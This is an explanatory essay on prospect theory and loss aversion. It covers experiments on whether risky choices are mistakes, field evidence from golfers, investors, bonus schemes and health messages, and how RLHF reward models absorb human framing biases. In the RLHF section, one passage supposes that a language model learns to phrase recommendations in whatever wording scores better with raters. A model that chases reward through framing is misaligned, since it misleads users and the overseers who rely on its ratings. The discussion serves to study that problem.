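The economist Peter Wakker accepts that people can show the pattern without risk but rejects what Oprea infers from it. In *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality* (2025), Wakker points out that Kahneman and Tversky never claimed the pattern was rational. They wrote in 1979 that departures from expected utility must lead to "normatively unacceptable consequences". They also derived their value function from general features of perception, such as how people judge brightness or temperature relative to what they are used to. If the theory rests on how people perceive quantities in general, finding the same distortions when people value money without risk supports it.

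Wakker traces much of the confusion to the word "preference". Economists usually use it to mean whatever a person's choices reveal, wise or not. Oprea explains in a footnote that he uses it only for the ranking that would serve the person best. In Oprea's sense, the claim that prospect theory doesn't describe true preferences repeats what Kahneman and Tversky said. In the usual sense, it would mean that people don't really choose as the theory describes, which the experiment doesn't show. Wakker adds that risky choices still count as risk preferences even if they share features with other choices.

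This is a good defence of prospect theory as a description, and Oprea largely agrees with it. In his reply, he says his results favour one long-standing interpretation of the theory, in which it describes mental shortcuts rather than tastes. Wakker and Oprea also agree that the patterns are a bad guide to what is good for people. But Oprea would leave the theory out of welfare analysis, whereas Wakker would use its formulas to remove the distortion from people's choices and recover the tastes underneath. Wakker's method needs accurate estimates of the distortion, and it assumes that the distortion is not part of what people want.

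### Three ways to look for bad choices

In *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption more broadly, with over 4,000 participants and 74,000 decisions. They call a choice improvable if someone with the same information and goals, but who could always find the best option, would choose differently. They prefer this term to "mistake" because a shortcut can be sensible for someone whose time is better spent on other things.

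In their main experiment, 999 people chose between bags of coloured tickets. A typical risky task offered $14 for certain or a 50% chance of $30, which is worth $15 on average. The sure amount was $1 below the gamble's expected value in half the tasks and $1 above it in the other half, so a person who always maximised expected value would take the sure amount half the time. Other tasks multiplied both probabilities by 0.2 to test for the common ratio effect. In the risk-free versions, every ticket in a bag paid the same amount, but participants had to work it out from a formula such as 50% of $30. One option in these tasks always paid more, by up to $1.

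Bernheim and colleagues used the tasks to compare three methods of finding improvable choices. First, they tested whether people understood the options by having them fill in the probability and payment for each colour of ticket. Second, they had people rate their confidence in each choice from 0 to 100. Third, they used Oprea's method of looking for the same pattern in tasks without risk. In the table, the common ratio gap is how much more often people took the safer option before the probabilities were scaled down than after.

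| Method | Choices compared | Took the safe option | Common ratio gap | What the method implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking understanding | Understood / misunderstood | 75% / 67% | 15 / 8 points | The patterns are not due to misunderstanding |
| Asking for confidence | Confidence of 50 or more / below 50 | 78% / 43% | 19 / −15 points | Choices without the patterns are improvable |
| Matching patterns | With risk / without risk | 76% / 64% | 17 / 14 points | Choices with the patterns are improvable |

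The second and third methods lead to opposite conclusions about the same behaviour. Treating low confidence as a sign of a bad choice suggests that people go wrong when they gamble, whereas using errors in risk-free tasks as the guide suggests that they go wrong when they play safe.

The first method is the most dependable of the three, but it misses many mistakes. In the risk-free tasks, where the right answer is known, about a quarter of the wrong choices came from people who had filled in the tables correctly. Some may have distrusted their arithmetic and taken the amount that needed no calculation. The method probably misses even more mistakes in risky tasks, because there is more to get wrong.

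### Why the methods conflict

When people felt less than fully confident in a choice, it was often because of the risk of a bad outcome rather than doubt about their decision. In a follow-up experiment, Bernheim and colleagues asked 600 people to rate how far each of eight possible reasons for feeling less than fully confident applied. For half of the risky choices, one of the top-rated reasons was that the chosen option might turn out badly. Reasons that would suggest a poor decision, such as not understanding the options or using an unreliable shortcut, came top for only 22%. A person who gambles knowingly can therefore report low confidence without regarding the gamble as a mistake. A more carefully worded question, which asked how certain people were that they had made their best decision, raised the share with reasons suggesting a poor decision only to 38%.

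Matching patterns in the risky and risk-free tasks are hard to interpret because people confuse the two. When participants filled in the tables for the risk-free tasks, 12% of their answers described at least one option as risky. In those cases, they chose the "safe" option 71% of the time, and the common ratio gap was 23 points. When they described the task as risk-free, the figures were 53% and 4 points, close to what people would choose if they made no errors. Filling in the tables before choosing also weakened the patterns in the risk-free tasks but barely changed them in the risky ones.

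These formulas differed from Oprea's boxes, so Bernheim and colleagues ran another experiment with 1,200 people that followed his format more closely. Participants saw the same bags in the risky and risk-free tasks, but a risk-free bag paid the total on all its tickets divided by 100. In the first set of tasks each person did, people took the "safe" option 60% of the time when there was no risk. This fell to 53% when a prominent reminder told them so. With real risk, it stayed at 76% to 78%.

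The quiz results also go against Oprea's explanation. If quiz errors identified people who take shortcuts in both risky and risk-free tasks, then in both, people without errors should choose more as if they had calculated each option's value. They did in the risk-free tasks, where they took the "safe" option 49% of the time. But in the risky tasks they took it 81% of the time, compared with 75% among people who had made errors. Oprea found the opposite relationship for lotteries in his own data, perhaps because he asked for valuations, and careless valuations exaggerate the fourfold pattern.

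Together, these experiments make it unlikely that risk aversion over small sums is mainly a failure to calculate. They are less informative about the fourfold pattern and loss aversion, because Bernheim and colleagues tested neither. Besides correcting a misunderstanding, the reminders may have encouraged people to do the sums. Oprea had expected clearer instructions to reduce errors more for mirrors than for lotteries, since a mirror has a correct answer and the choice in a lottery depends on a person's taste for risk. That expectation is reasonable, but it makes his account hard to test with mirrors, because the account fits both a small difference between the tasks and a large one.

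The experiments also don't show that the risky choices were good ones. A choice that passes an incomplete test may still have a better alternative, and Bernheim and colleagues conclude only that researchers need better methods.

Researchers can also ask people whether they regard a particular choice as a mistake. Oprea cites Nielsen and Rehbeck's 2022 study as evidence that people want to follow the rules of expected utility theory and break them by accident. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed that study and ran a new experiment with 451 people. They confirmed that people say they want to follow the rules, but found no evidence that people see it as a mistake to break the independence rule, as they do in the Allais paradox. The same was true of choosing a dominated gamble, even though such a gamble is worse for anyone who prefers more money to less.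 People can therefore fail to recognise clear errors, so the fact that they don't call a choice a mistake is weak evidence that it reflects a considered preference.

### Imprecise perception and uncertain values

The fourfold pattern could also arise in people who pay attention and understand the task, if they have only a rough sense of what the numbers mean. Several economists, including Vieider, have built models on this idea. Someone with a vague impression of "10%" may combine it with a general expectation of how likely things usually are. The vaguer the impression, the more it makes sense to rely on the expectation. A simple version is:

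perceived probability = s · stated probability + (1 − s) · usual probability

Here s is between 0 and 1, and lower values mean less precise perception. If s is 0.66 and the usual probability is 35%, a 10% chance feels like 18.5% and a 90% chance feels like 71%. These are almost exactly the weights from the 1992 formula. The match shows that imprecise perception could produce the same behaviour as a distorted taste for risk. It isn't evidence that people think this way, because two adjustable numbers can fit any two weights.

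Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber (2023) proposed a similar account based on people's uncertainty about their own valuations, which they call cognitive uncertainty. A person who is unsure what a gamble is worth gives an answer closer to some default, such as the middle of the scale. According to Oprea's summary, they measured this uncertainty directly, also made tasks more complex, and traced probability weighting and errors in forecasting and belief updating largely to this uncertainty. Oprea's participants fit this account in some respects. In both lotteries and mirrors, the pattern was stronger among those who thought they had probably chosen badly and those who answered differently when a task was repeated.

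Unlike random answering, such a pull towards the middle moves each person's typical answer, so it would show up in medians as well as means and could help to explain the 1992 results. But by itself it doesn't explain why people undervalue likely gains by more than they overvalue unlikely ones. A general dislike of complexity might account for the difference. De Clippel, Moscariello and colleagues found that most people undervalue options they find complex, in tasks ranging from updating beliefs to judging images.

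The findings on confidence are a problem for this account, at least for choices between two options. If uncertain people fall back on a default, they should respond less to changes in the probabilities and payments. Bernheim and colleagues found this in risk-free tasks, but in risky tasks less confident people responded more. People often report low confidence in a risky choice just because the gamble might lose, so confidence may be a poor measure of the uncertainty Enke and Graeber have in mind.

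If the account is right, the fourfold pattern arises because people rely on past experience when their impression of the numbers is imprecise. This is a good way to use such an impression, even though someone with a clearer view would choose better, so the pattern is neither a taste for long shots nor simple carelessness. Oprea notes that there is little evidence that telling people the expected value, which might give them that clearer view, changes how they value lotteries. He suggests that they still have to work out how much risk they are willing to take, and may go on using the same shortcuts. The lack of a clear effect is equally consistent with people having known roughly what the lottery was worth all along and wanting it anyway.

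## Evidence from markets, workplaces and public messages

People in experiments usually have little practice at the task and little money at stake. Some economists, including Steven Levitt and John List, doubt that experimental patterns carry over to markets, where experience, competition and large sums could remove them. Field studies have found behaviour resembling loss aversion among professional golfers and among investors who avoid selling at a loss. But attempts to use loss aversion to make people work harder have not worked reliably, and wording health messages in terms of losses has barely changed what people intend to do.

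### Golfers putting for par

*Is Tiger Woods Loss Averse?* (Pope and Schweitzer, 2011) looked for loss aversion on the PGA Tour, a professional golf circuit. The player who takes the fewest strokes over 72 holes wins the tournament, so a stroke saved counts the same on every hole. But each hole also has a par, the number of strokes a professional often needs to finish it. One stroke fewer is a birdie, and one more is a bogey. A golfer who misses a putt (a short shot near the hole) for birdie will usually still make par, while one who misses a putt for par will usually make a bogey.

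If par is the reference point and value is otherwise proportional to strokes, sinking the two putts is worth:

Birdie putt: v(1) − v(0) = 1

Par putt: v(0) − v(−1) = λ

A golfer with a lambda above 1 should therefore try harder on par putts and sink more of them. How many more depends on how much the extra concentration helps, so a gap in accuracy can be a sign of loss aversion but can't show how large lambda is.

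The Tour uses lasers to record where each ball stops, to within an inch. Pope and Schweitzer analysed 2.5 million putts that 421 golfers took between 2004 and 2009. The table shows how much less often golfers sank birdie putts than par putts.

| What the comparison allows for | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Distance to the hole | 3.6 |
| Also the player and earlier putts on the same green | 2.6 |
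| Also the particular hole and the ball's position around it | 2.8 |
| Length of the approach shot to the green | 0.6 to 0.8 |

The most serious rival explanation is learning. A par putt is often the golfer's second putt on that green, so the golfer has already seen how the ball rolls. Golfers may also learn from watching their approach shot land, and par putts tend to follow shorter approach shots. When Pope and Schweitzer allowed for this, the gap fell below one point but remained statistically significant. They point out that the smaller gap may also reflect noise or different expectations, because this comparison relies on longer holes, where professionals often expect to beat par.

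Pope and Schweitzer also matched 2,828 pairs of putts that started within an inch of each other on the same hole on the same day. Golfers sank 88.0% of the par putts and 83.5% of the birdie putts. The matching rules out differences in position as the explanation for this gap, but golfers putting for par were still more likely to have already putted on that green.

The gap shrank from 3.8 points in the first round of a tournament to 2.1 in the fourth. Pope and Schweitzer argue that loss aversion could explain this decline if golfers think less about par and more about their rivals as the tournament goes on, but that learning or awkward positions would not. Their case against learning is weaker than the one against position, because golfers who have already played a green three times have less to learn from another shot on it.

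Other predictions of prospect theory had mixed success. The theory predicts that golfers will be more cautious over gains, and their missed long birdie putts did stop about 1.6 inches shorter than their missed long par putts. This made the next putt slightly easier, but not by enough to offset the extra misses. The curvature of the value function also implies that golfers should try less hard on bogey putts than on par putts, because they are already behind, but they sank bogey putts slightly more often than par putts.

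Pope and Schweitzer calculate that golfers would save more than one stroke per tournament if they sank birdie putts as reliably as par putts. For the top 20 players of 2007, one stroke per tournament was worth an average of $640,000 over the year. With the lowest estimates in the table, the saving would be only about a third of a stroke. Pope and Schweitzer also acknowledge that golfers may be unable to concentrate equally hard on every putt, in which case some of the loss is unavoidable.

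### Investors who keep losing shares

Many investors sell shares that have risen since they bought them and keep shares that have fallen. Economists call this the disposition effect. Suppose that a share bought for $50 now costs $40 and is equally likely to go to $50 or $30. Selling it means a certain loss of $10, and keeping it means an even chance of losing $20 or nothing. With the 1992 parameters, and leaving out lambda because it multiplies both sides, the losses weigh:

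Sell: 10^0.88 ≈ 7.6

Keep: 0.454 · 20^0.88 ≈ 6.3

Keeping the share hurts less than selling it. If the share had instead risen to $60 and was equally likely to go to $70 or $50, selling would be worth 7.6 and keeping it only 5.9, so the investor would sell. *What 18 years of brokerage data reveals about selling losing stocks* (Dolan, 2026) attributes the disposition effect to a hatred of losing money, but in this example curvature and probability weighting produce it, as in the disease problem.

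Limit orders can also create the appearance of a disposition effect. A limit order to sell tells a broker to sell only if the price reaches a chosen level. An investor who sets that level above the current price will sell only if the share rises, so the records will show more sales of rising shares even if the investor has no preference for selling them. This could distort the evidence considerably, because small investors use limit orders far more than orders to trade immediately, according to an early version of De Winne, Luong and Palan (2022).

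In the final version of *Retail Investors' Disposition Effect and Order Choices*, De Winne, Palan and Luong (2026) tested how much limit orders bias the measured disposition effect. They had 213 people trade five simulated shares in two rounds, one without limit orders. According to Dolan, limit orders biased the measure slightly, but people with a strong disposition effect in one round generally had a strong one in the other.

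De Winne and colleagues studied over 5.5 million orders that more than 26,000 customers of a Belgian online broker placed between 2003 and 2021. They measured each investor's disposition effect from trades in one three-year period, then looked at the same investor's orders in the next. Investors with a strong effect placed relatively more sell orders for shares that had risen. When a share had fallen, they were more likely to ask for at least what they had paid for it, to set their price further above the market, and to leave the order open until they cancelled it.

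Bian, Chan and colleagues found a similar pattern in orders from all investors on the Shanghai Stock Exchange. Investors priced their sell orders less aggressively when a share had lost money, and the larger the loss, the less aggressive the pricing.

These orders are good evidence that the purchase price influences investors, since that price doesn't affect how a share will perform next. They are weaker evidence for prospect theory, because an investor who believes that fallen shares usually recover, or who doesn't want to admit a bad decision, would also hold out for the original price. The Belgian results also compare investors who have strong and weak disposition effects, so they show how the habit works rather than how much it costs a typical investor.

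### Pay that workers can lose

Employers can test loss aversion more directly by describing the same bonus in different ways. Hossain and List (2012), in *The Behavioralist Visits the Factory*, did this at a Chinese electronics manufacturer. They promised some workers a bonus for meeting a production target and told others that they had provisionally received the same bonus but would lose it if they missed the target. Both bonuses raised output, but the threat of a loss raised team output by about 1% more than the promise of a gain, and the difference persisted throughout the experiment. An extra 1% is worth having when it takes only a change of wording, but it is far smaller than a lambda of 2 might suggest.

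An experiment with American teachers initially found much larger effects. In *Enhancing the Efficacy of Teacher Incentives through Loss Aversion* (2012), Fryer, Levitt and colleagues paid teachers a bonus in advance and asked them to return it if their students did not improve enough. Maths scores rose by 0.20 to 0.40 standard deviations, equivalent, according to the working paper, to improving teacher quality by more than one standard deviation.

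The published article, *Enhancing the Efficacy of Teacher Incentives through Framing* (Fryer, Levitt and colleagues, 2022), reports that bonuses paid in advance had large effects in the first wave, none in the second, and an average effect of 0.124 standard deviations across the two. Bonuses paid at the end of the year had a smaller effect that was not statistically significant, but a significant result for one kind of bonus and a non-significant result for the other do not establish that their effects differ. Paying in advance also changes more than the frame, since teachers have the money months earlier.

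Loss framing reduced sales in an experiment with 294 car dealerships. In *The Negative Consequences of Loss-Framed Performance Incentives*, Pierce, Rees-Jones and Blank (2025) randomly assigned dealers to receive sales bonuses either afterwards or in advance, and the manufacturer took back advance bonuses if dealers missed their targets. According to WashU Olin's *Research reveals claw-back bonus schemes can lead to big losses* (2024), the advance bonuses cut unit sales by an estimated 5%, or more than $45 million in four months. The manufacturer had originally wanted to use them across its network, which the researchers estimate would have cost over $1 billion a year.

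Pierce and colleagues describe their estimates as "somewhat statistically imprecise", so the exact loss is uncertain. They suggest that the threat of repayment can encourage dealers to game the scheme by doing things that help them reach a target without selling more cars overall. If so, dealers may well have been loss averse, caring a great deal about keeping the bonus but putting their extra effort into the wrong activities.

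Laboratory experiments on pay have found an average benefit of about a third of a standard deviation, compared with close to zero in field experiments. Small laboratory studies with disappointing results may have gone unpublished, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean that real jobs weaken loss aversion. The field average is the better guide for employers, though the effect can be negative, as it was at the dealerships.

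### Does experience remove the bias?

*Does market experience eliminate market anomalies?* (List, 2003) studied the endowment effect in two real marketplaces. People with more trading experience showed less of it, and their behaviour approached what standard economic theory predicts. This could be because people who are reluctant to part with their possessions don't become traders. List ran an experiment to separate this selection effect from the effect of experience itself, and concluded that experience played a significant role.

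Golfers do not seem to benefit in the same way. Pope and Schweitzer found that 94% of players sank birdie putts less often than par putts, and a player's world ranking had no significant relationship with the size of the gap (p = 0.90). However, all of these players were professionals with at least 1,000 recorded putts, so years of practice may already have reduced the gap in all of them.

Golfers may also have less opportunity to learn than traders. A trader who turns down a good exchange can see what it would have brought, but a golfer who misses a birdie putt can't know whether concentrating a little more would have helped. Tiger Woods defended the preference after a round in 2007, saying he thought it was more important to make big par putts than birdie putts.

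It is also unclear what List's traders had learned. People who buy goods to resell them may not regard a sale as a loss, so experience could have changed their reference point without changing their lambda. Practice could also have cleared up the misunderstandings that Plott and Zeiler blame for much of the endowment effect in laboratories. List's results are therefore good evidence that experience can remove the endowment effect from familiar trades, but they don't show that the same people would be less loss averse about a bet or an investment.

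### Health messages and nudges

Public health messages often use goal framing. Dorison, Lerner and colleagues (2022), in *In COVID-19 Health Messaging, Loss Framing Increases Anxiety with Little-to-No Concomitant Benefits*, compared loss-framed and gain-framed messages among 15,929 people in 84 countries during the pandemic. Some participants read that they could endanger themselves and others by not following a set of precautions, while other participants read that they could protect themselves and others by following them.

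The loss-framed messages made people more anxious, but had little or no effect on whether they intended to take precautions, what they thought of pandemic policies, or whether they sought more information. The results were consistent across countries, three wordings of the messages and 560 ways of processing the data. About 8,000 people read each kind of message, enough that the study would usually have detected a difference of only 0.05 standard deviations. The study does not show whether people behaved differently afterwards, but a message that leaves intentions unchanged is unlikely to change behaviour much.

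Framing is a type of nudge, a technique that changes how a choice appears without removing options or altering their costs much. Another nudge is to make one option the default, which people get unless they choose otherwise. Governments have set up "nudge units" to test such techniques on real services. *Defaults versus framing* (Chandrashekar, Adelina and colleagues, 2023) reports that Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos found in 2022 that nudges had larger effects in the published literature than in trials run by nudge units in the United States.

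Selective publication is a likely reason, since a nudge unit's records can include trials that no one would have submitted to a journal. But the two groups of trials may also differ in what they tested. A new default on a form and a reworded letter are both nudges, but there is no reason to expect them to work equally well.

The same problem led to a dispute over a 2022 meta-analysis. Stephanie Mertens and her co-authors combined several hundred estimates and concluded that nudges have a small to medium effect on average. Maximilian Maier and others replied that there was no evidence of an average effect after correcting more strongly for publication bias. Even if they are right, some nudges could still work, because an average near zero can include both effective and useless ones. But their reply makes it unsafe to predict a new nudge's effect from the published average.

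Chandrashekar and colleagues show that individual nudges can be unpredictable. They repeated two well-known experiments on defaults with 1,920 Americans. Making organ donation the default again raised the number of people who agreed to donate in an imagined scenario. But a default had no detectable effect on whether people agreed to hear about future health surveys. More people did agree when the form read "Notify me" than when it read "Do NOT notify me", although the wording had no significant effect in the original study. The effect of the wording may have little to do with gains and losses, because people who wanted to be notified had to answer "no" to the second version, and some may have misread it.

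### What field data cannot settle

Researchers using field data have to infer what people are comparing their results with, whereas in a laboratory they can set up the comparison themselves, for example by giving someone $20 and then threatening to take some of it away. In golf, par is an unusually clear candidate, but a professional playing an easy hole may expect a birdie and be disappointed with par. The economists Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin proposed in 2006 that people's reference points are their expectations.

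Pope and Schweitzer tested this idea by comparing holes of different difficulty. If golfers judge their score against the hole's average score, the gap between par and birdie putts should be largest where that average is close to par and smaller on easier and harder holes. The gap fell from 2.9 points to 2.3 on the hardest holes, but it did not fall on the easiest.

Studies of taxi drivers face the same difficulty. A driver with a fixed daily earnings target should go home earlier when fares rise, because the target takes less time to reach. Kirk Doran found in 2008 that drivers who otherwise seemed to have targets did not change their hours after a permanent fare increase. Pope and Schweitzer regard this as consistent with Kőszegi and Rabin's theory, because drivers who expect to earn more will raise their targets. This explanation is reasonable, but it means that some version of the theory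 can fit the results whether or not drivers change their hours. To test the theory properly, researchers have to specify the reference point before looking at the results.

Randomised trials such as those with teachers and car dealers can show that a way of paying people changed their behaviour, but not that the workers regarded a bonus paid in advance as their own money. If a trial finds no effect, the workers may not be loss averse, or they may never have regarded the bonus as theirs.

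Researchers also tend to study places where they expect to find the effect. Pope and Schweitzer reasonably call golf an ideal setting for their test, because every hole has an official target and players mark on their scorecards whether they beat it. Few jobs have anything similar. A clear effect in golf shows that loss aversion can persist despite large stakes and expert competition, but it probably overstates how much loss aversion matters in ordinary work.

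## Human judgements as training data for AI: how biases are modelled

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way to train AI systems on human judgements, relies on a choice model that treats people's inconsistencies as random errors. Framing effects are systematic, so RLHF can treat the effect of a question's wording as a preference. Researchers have tried to model the biases explicitly, but nobody can separate bias from preference using the judgements alone.

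### From comparisons to scores

In RLHF, people read two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and produces a score. They then train the language model to write answers that score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model they started with.

The choices show only which answer won, so developers need a rule that links choices to scores. They typically use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

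P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

The probability that answer A wins is the logistic function of its lead, which is its score minus the other answer's score. If the scores are equal, each answer wins half the time. A lead of 1 point gives A a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 2 points gives it 88%. Conversely, a researcher who knows that A wins a proportion P of comparisons can calculate its lead as ln(P / (1 − P)).

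During training, the reward model's penalty for each comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's choice. If it scored the chosen answer 1 point above the rejected one, the penalty is 0.31. If it scored the chosen answer 1 point below, the penalty is 1.31. Training adjusts the scores to minimize the total penalty.

In the Bradley-Terry model, people sometimes pick the worse answer, and they do so more often when the two answers' scores are close. Many versions multiply the score difference by a "rationality parameter", beta, which is higher for people who choose more consistently. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, point out that a fixed beta treats every error as uniform noise. Such errors matter less as the data grow, because the better answer still wins more often than it loses, but a bias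 that pushes most people in the same direction does not average out.

### What happens when two frames are pooled

The disease problem shows how framing affects the scores. In the 1981 experiment, 72% of people chose the sure option in the gain frame, so its score advantage is ln(0.72/0.28), or +0.94. In the loss frame, 22% chose it, which gives −1.27. Suppose a developer collects equal numbers of answers under each wording and doesn't record which wording each person saw. Overall, 47% of the answers favour the sure option, so the reward model learns an advantage of −0.12, which is close to indifference even though both groups had a clear preference.

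The table repeats the calculation for two later results.

| Data | Sure option's advantage, gain frame | Loss frame | Equal pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease problem, 1981 (Tversky and Kahneman) | +0.94 | −1.27 | −0.12 |
| Disease problem, 36 samples (Klein and colleagues) | +0.58 | −0.58 | 0.00 |
| Complete descriptions of both options (DeKay) | +1.10 | +0.62 | +0.85 |

The size of the framing effect therefore determines whether pooling answers can change which option scores higher. With DeKay's complete descriptions, most people prefer the sure option in both frames, so pooling changes only the strength of that preference. With the original wording, the option that scores higher depends on the share of answers from each frame. If 80% of the 1981 answers had come from the gain frame, the sure option's advantage would have been +0.49.

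More data would not help, since a million answers in equal proportions would only make the estimate of −0.12 more precise. A score near zero can still cause harm, because a system that picks the highest-scoring option would choose the gamble every time, however small its lead.

This example assumes that the reward model's input doesn't include the wording, as when the frame is in the instructions to raters or in an interface that the training data leave out. If the wording is part of the answers, the reward model can learn separate scores for "200 people will be saved" and "400 people will die" and reproduce the majority choice under each. The framing effect is then modelled as a preference. A language model trained on those scores might learn to mention lives saved when it recommends the sure option, because that wording scores better.

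### Hidden context

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, give a general account of this problem. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's judgements but is not an input to the reward model. Their examples include the rater's identity, the instructions the rater received, and irrational or noisy decisions. An unrecorded frame also fits this definition. They also note that the standard set-up assumes the order of the answers makes no difference.

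Siththaranjan and colleagues assume that a person's value for an answer depends on both the answer and the hidden context, and that the person picks whichever answer is worth more in that context. They prove that the learned scores then rank answers by Borda count, which is an answer's average chance of winning against the alternatives. This reflects how often people prefer an answer, but not how strongly.

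They illustrate the consequences with an imaginary chatbot that advises high school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users prefer other content by 1 unit of value, while the other 20% gain 10 units from reading about the grant. On average, mentioning the grant is worth 1.2 units more (0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1). But it wins only 20% of the comparisons, so the reward model learns to favour answers that leave it out.

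With framing effects, the more common wording can determine which option ranks highest. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose estimating a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single number. In their tests on data that combined helpfulness and harmlessness ratings, this revealed where the two conflicted. A developer can take a wide range as a sign that something unrecorded is affecting people's judgements, but can't tell from it whether the cause is a biased wording or a real disagreement about values.

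### Why behaviour alone cannot separate values from biases

Recording the frame would solve only part of the problem. Suppose that the sure option's score advantage is the sum of what people really prefer and the effect of the wording:

Gain frame: +0.94 = real preference + effect of the gain wording

Loss frame: −1.27 = real preference + effect of the loss wording

These are two equations with three unknowns, so many solutions fit perfectly.

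| Assumption | Real preference | Effect of gain wording | Effect of loss wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wordings distort equally, in opposite directions | −0.16 | +1.1 | −1.1 |
| Only the loss wording distorts | +0.94 | 0 | −2.21 |
| Only the gain wording distorts | −1.27 | +2.21 | 0 |

The second row implies that people want the sure option, and the third that they want the gamble. Collecting more answers to the same two questions cannot show which is correct.

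Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a much more general version of this result. They model a person as a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a "planner", which turns those wants into actions and includes all the person's biases. An observer sees only the actions. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function.

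The proof is short, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the observed behaviour. An observer could conclude that a person wants nothing and acts out of habit. The same actions also fit a perfectly rational person who wanted to do exactly that, or someone who wants the opposite and always chooses the worst action for getting it. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows how the person would act in every situation, so watching for longer would not help.

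Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists often do when several fit equally well, does not work here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that could generate the planner and the reward function. The absurd explanations above need little more than a description of the behaviour, so they are among the simplest. Reversing both what a person wants and how the person pursues it takes very little extra code, so simplicity can't distinguish a sensible reward function from its opposite.

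The proof assumes a reasonable programming language, because someone could invent a language in which the right explanation had the shortest code. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, but do not prove, that the explanation people would accept is more complicated than the absurd ones. Their argument is plausible, since a realistic account of human bias would have to explain details such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

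People infer each other's wishes all the time, and their inferences often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", which are beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour. An AI system would need such assumptions too, and couldn't learn them from observation alone. But people don't always agree on them. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked about the Allais paradox in 1974, participants disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Wakker and Oprea disagree in a similar way about welfare analysis.

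### Assuming a bias

One way to supply the missing assumption is to specify the bias in advance. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) did this for hyperbolic discounting, a tendency to value immediate rewards disproportionately. In its model, a reward that arrives after a delay of d keeps 1/(1 + kd) of its value. If k is 1 and the delay is in days, a person prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, which is worth $55 to them. But they prefer $110 in 31 days, worth $3.44, to $100 in 30 days, worth $3.23, and will switch to the $100 as the date approaches.

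Evans and colleagues imagined someone walking to a vegetarian cafe who passes a donut shop and stops there. Someone who wanted donuts all along would have gone to a closer branch, but the choice makes sense if the person prefers the cafe and gave in to temptation. In one test, the simulated person ate at the donut chain twice and at the cafe once. A standard model inferred a preference for donuts, while the model with hyperbolic discounting gave a 59% probability that the person preferred the cafe.

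That probability is only slightly better than a coin toss, though it rose when the researchers assumed that people make fewer random errors. The researchers also asked 120 people to explain similar journeys, and they rated temptation highest. These people had already seen the walker go to the cafe twice, which made temptation an obvious explanation. Their agreement shows that the assumption built into the model is one people ordinarily make about behaviour, but not that it is true.

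Assuming the wrong bias can be worse than assuming no bias. Suppose a system assumes everyone has a lambda of 2.25, and someone accepts an even chance of winning $6 or losing $10. A person with a lambda of 0.5 would accept because the loss counts as only $5. But the system counts the loss as $22.50, so it might wrongly infer that the $6 prize is worth more than that to this person. Campos-Mercade and colleagues classified about a quarter of their participants as gain-seeking, so such people are not rare.

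If the model of the bias is correct, irrational behaviour can reveal more about a person's preferences than rational behaviour. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a person who could walk past a dangerous hole to reach one of two rewards. A rational person keeps away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so an observer can't tell which one they prefer. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward. The observer can learn the optimist's preference from this only if they know the person is an optimist. An observer who thought the person was rational would misjudge how much the reward was worth.

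### Learning a bias from data

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to avoid choosing a bias in advance. They trained a neural network to imitate how simulated people planned routes around a grid, then used it to work out what those people wanted. The simulated people had biases such as overconfidence, short-sightedness and hyperbolic discounting.

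Because of Armstrong and Mindermann's result, Shah and colleagues still had to assume that each person plans in the same way on similar tasks. They also had to assume either that people are close to optimal or that the researcher knows what people want in some of the tasks. If the researcher knows some of the goals, the network can learn the bias from those tasks and apply it to tasks where the goal is unknown.

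Learning the bias sometimes worked better than assuming the wrong one. But the neural network planned less accurately than an exact calculation, and the lost accuracy outweighed the benefit of learning the bias. Shah and colleagues concluded that systems would need to combine data with existing knowledge of human biases. Neural networks have improved enormously since 2019, so the experiment is now mainly of historical interest as a test of what they can do. Extra assumptions are still needed, because that need doesn't depend on the quality of the network.

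It is also doubtful whether people keep the same bias while learning. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, study how to infer the preferences of someone who starts out choosing badly and improves. They prove that some methods work under certain assumptions about how the person learns, and that in other cases no such guarantee is possible.

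Horter and colleagues (2026) model bias within RLHF itself by giving each comparison its own beta. A language model estimates the probability D that the person's choice reflects a cognitive bias, and the formula is:

beta = logistic(k · (threshold − D))

A suspicious choice gets a beta near 0 and hardly affects training, while an unsuspicious one gets a beta near 1. The researchers chose the threshold and k, which controls how sharply beta falls, by trying different values.

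They tested this on questions about 29 biases, each with a correct answer and a typical biased answer. Three quarters of the training labels favoured the biased answer. The language model gave the correct answer 42.4% of the time before this training, 1.8% after standard training with a fixed beta, and 67.6% after training with a varying beta. When five out of six labels were biased, accuracy with a varying beta fell to 53.5%.

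This is a large improvement, but it comes from the estimate of which choices are biased. If biased labels outnumber correct ones by three to one, the correct answer scores higher only if its labels have more than three times the beta of the biased ones. Accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points for biases that the judging model usually detected, and by at most 1 point for those it could barely detect.

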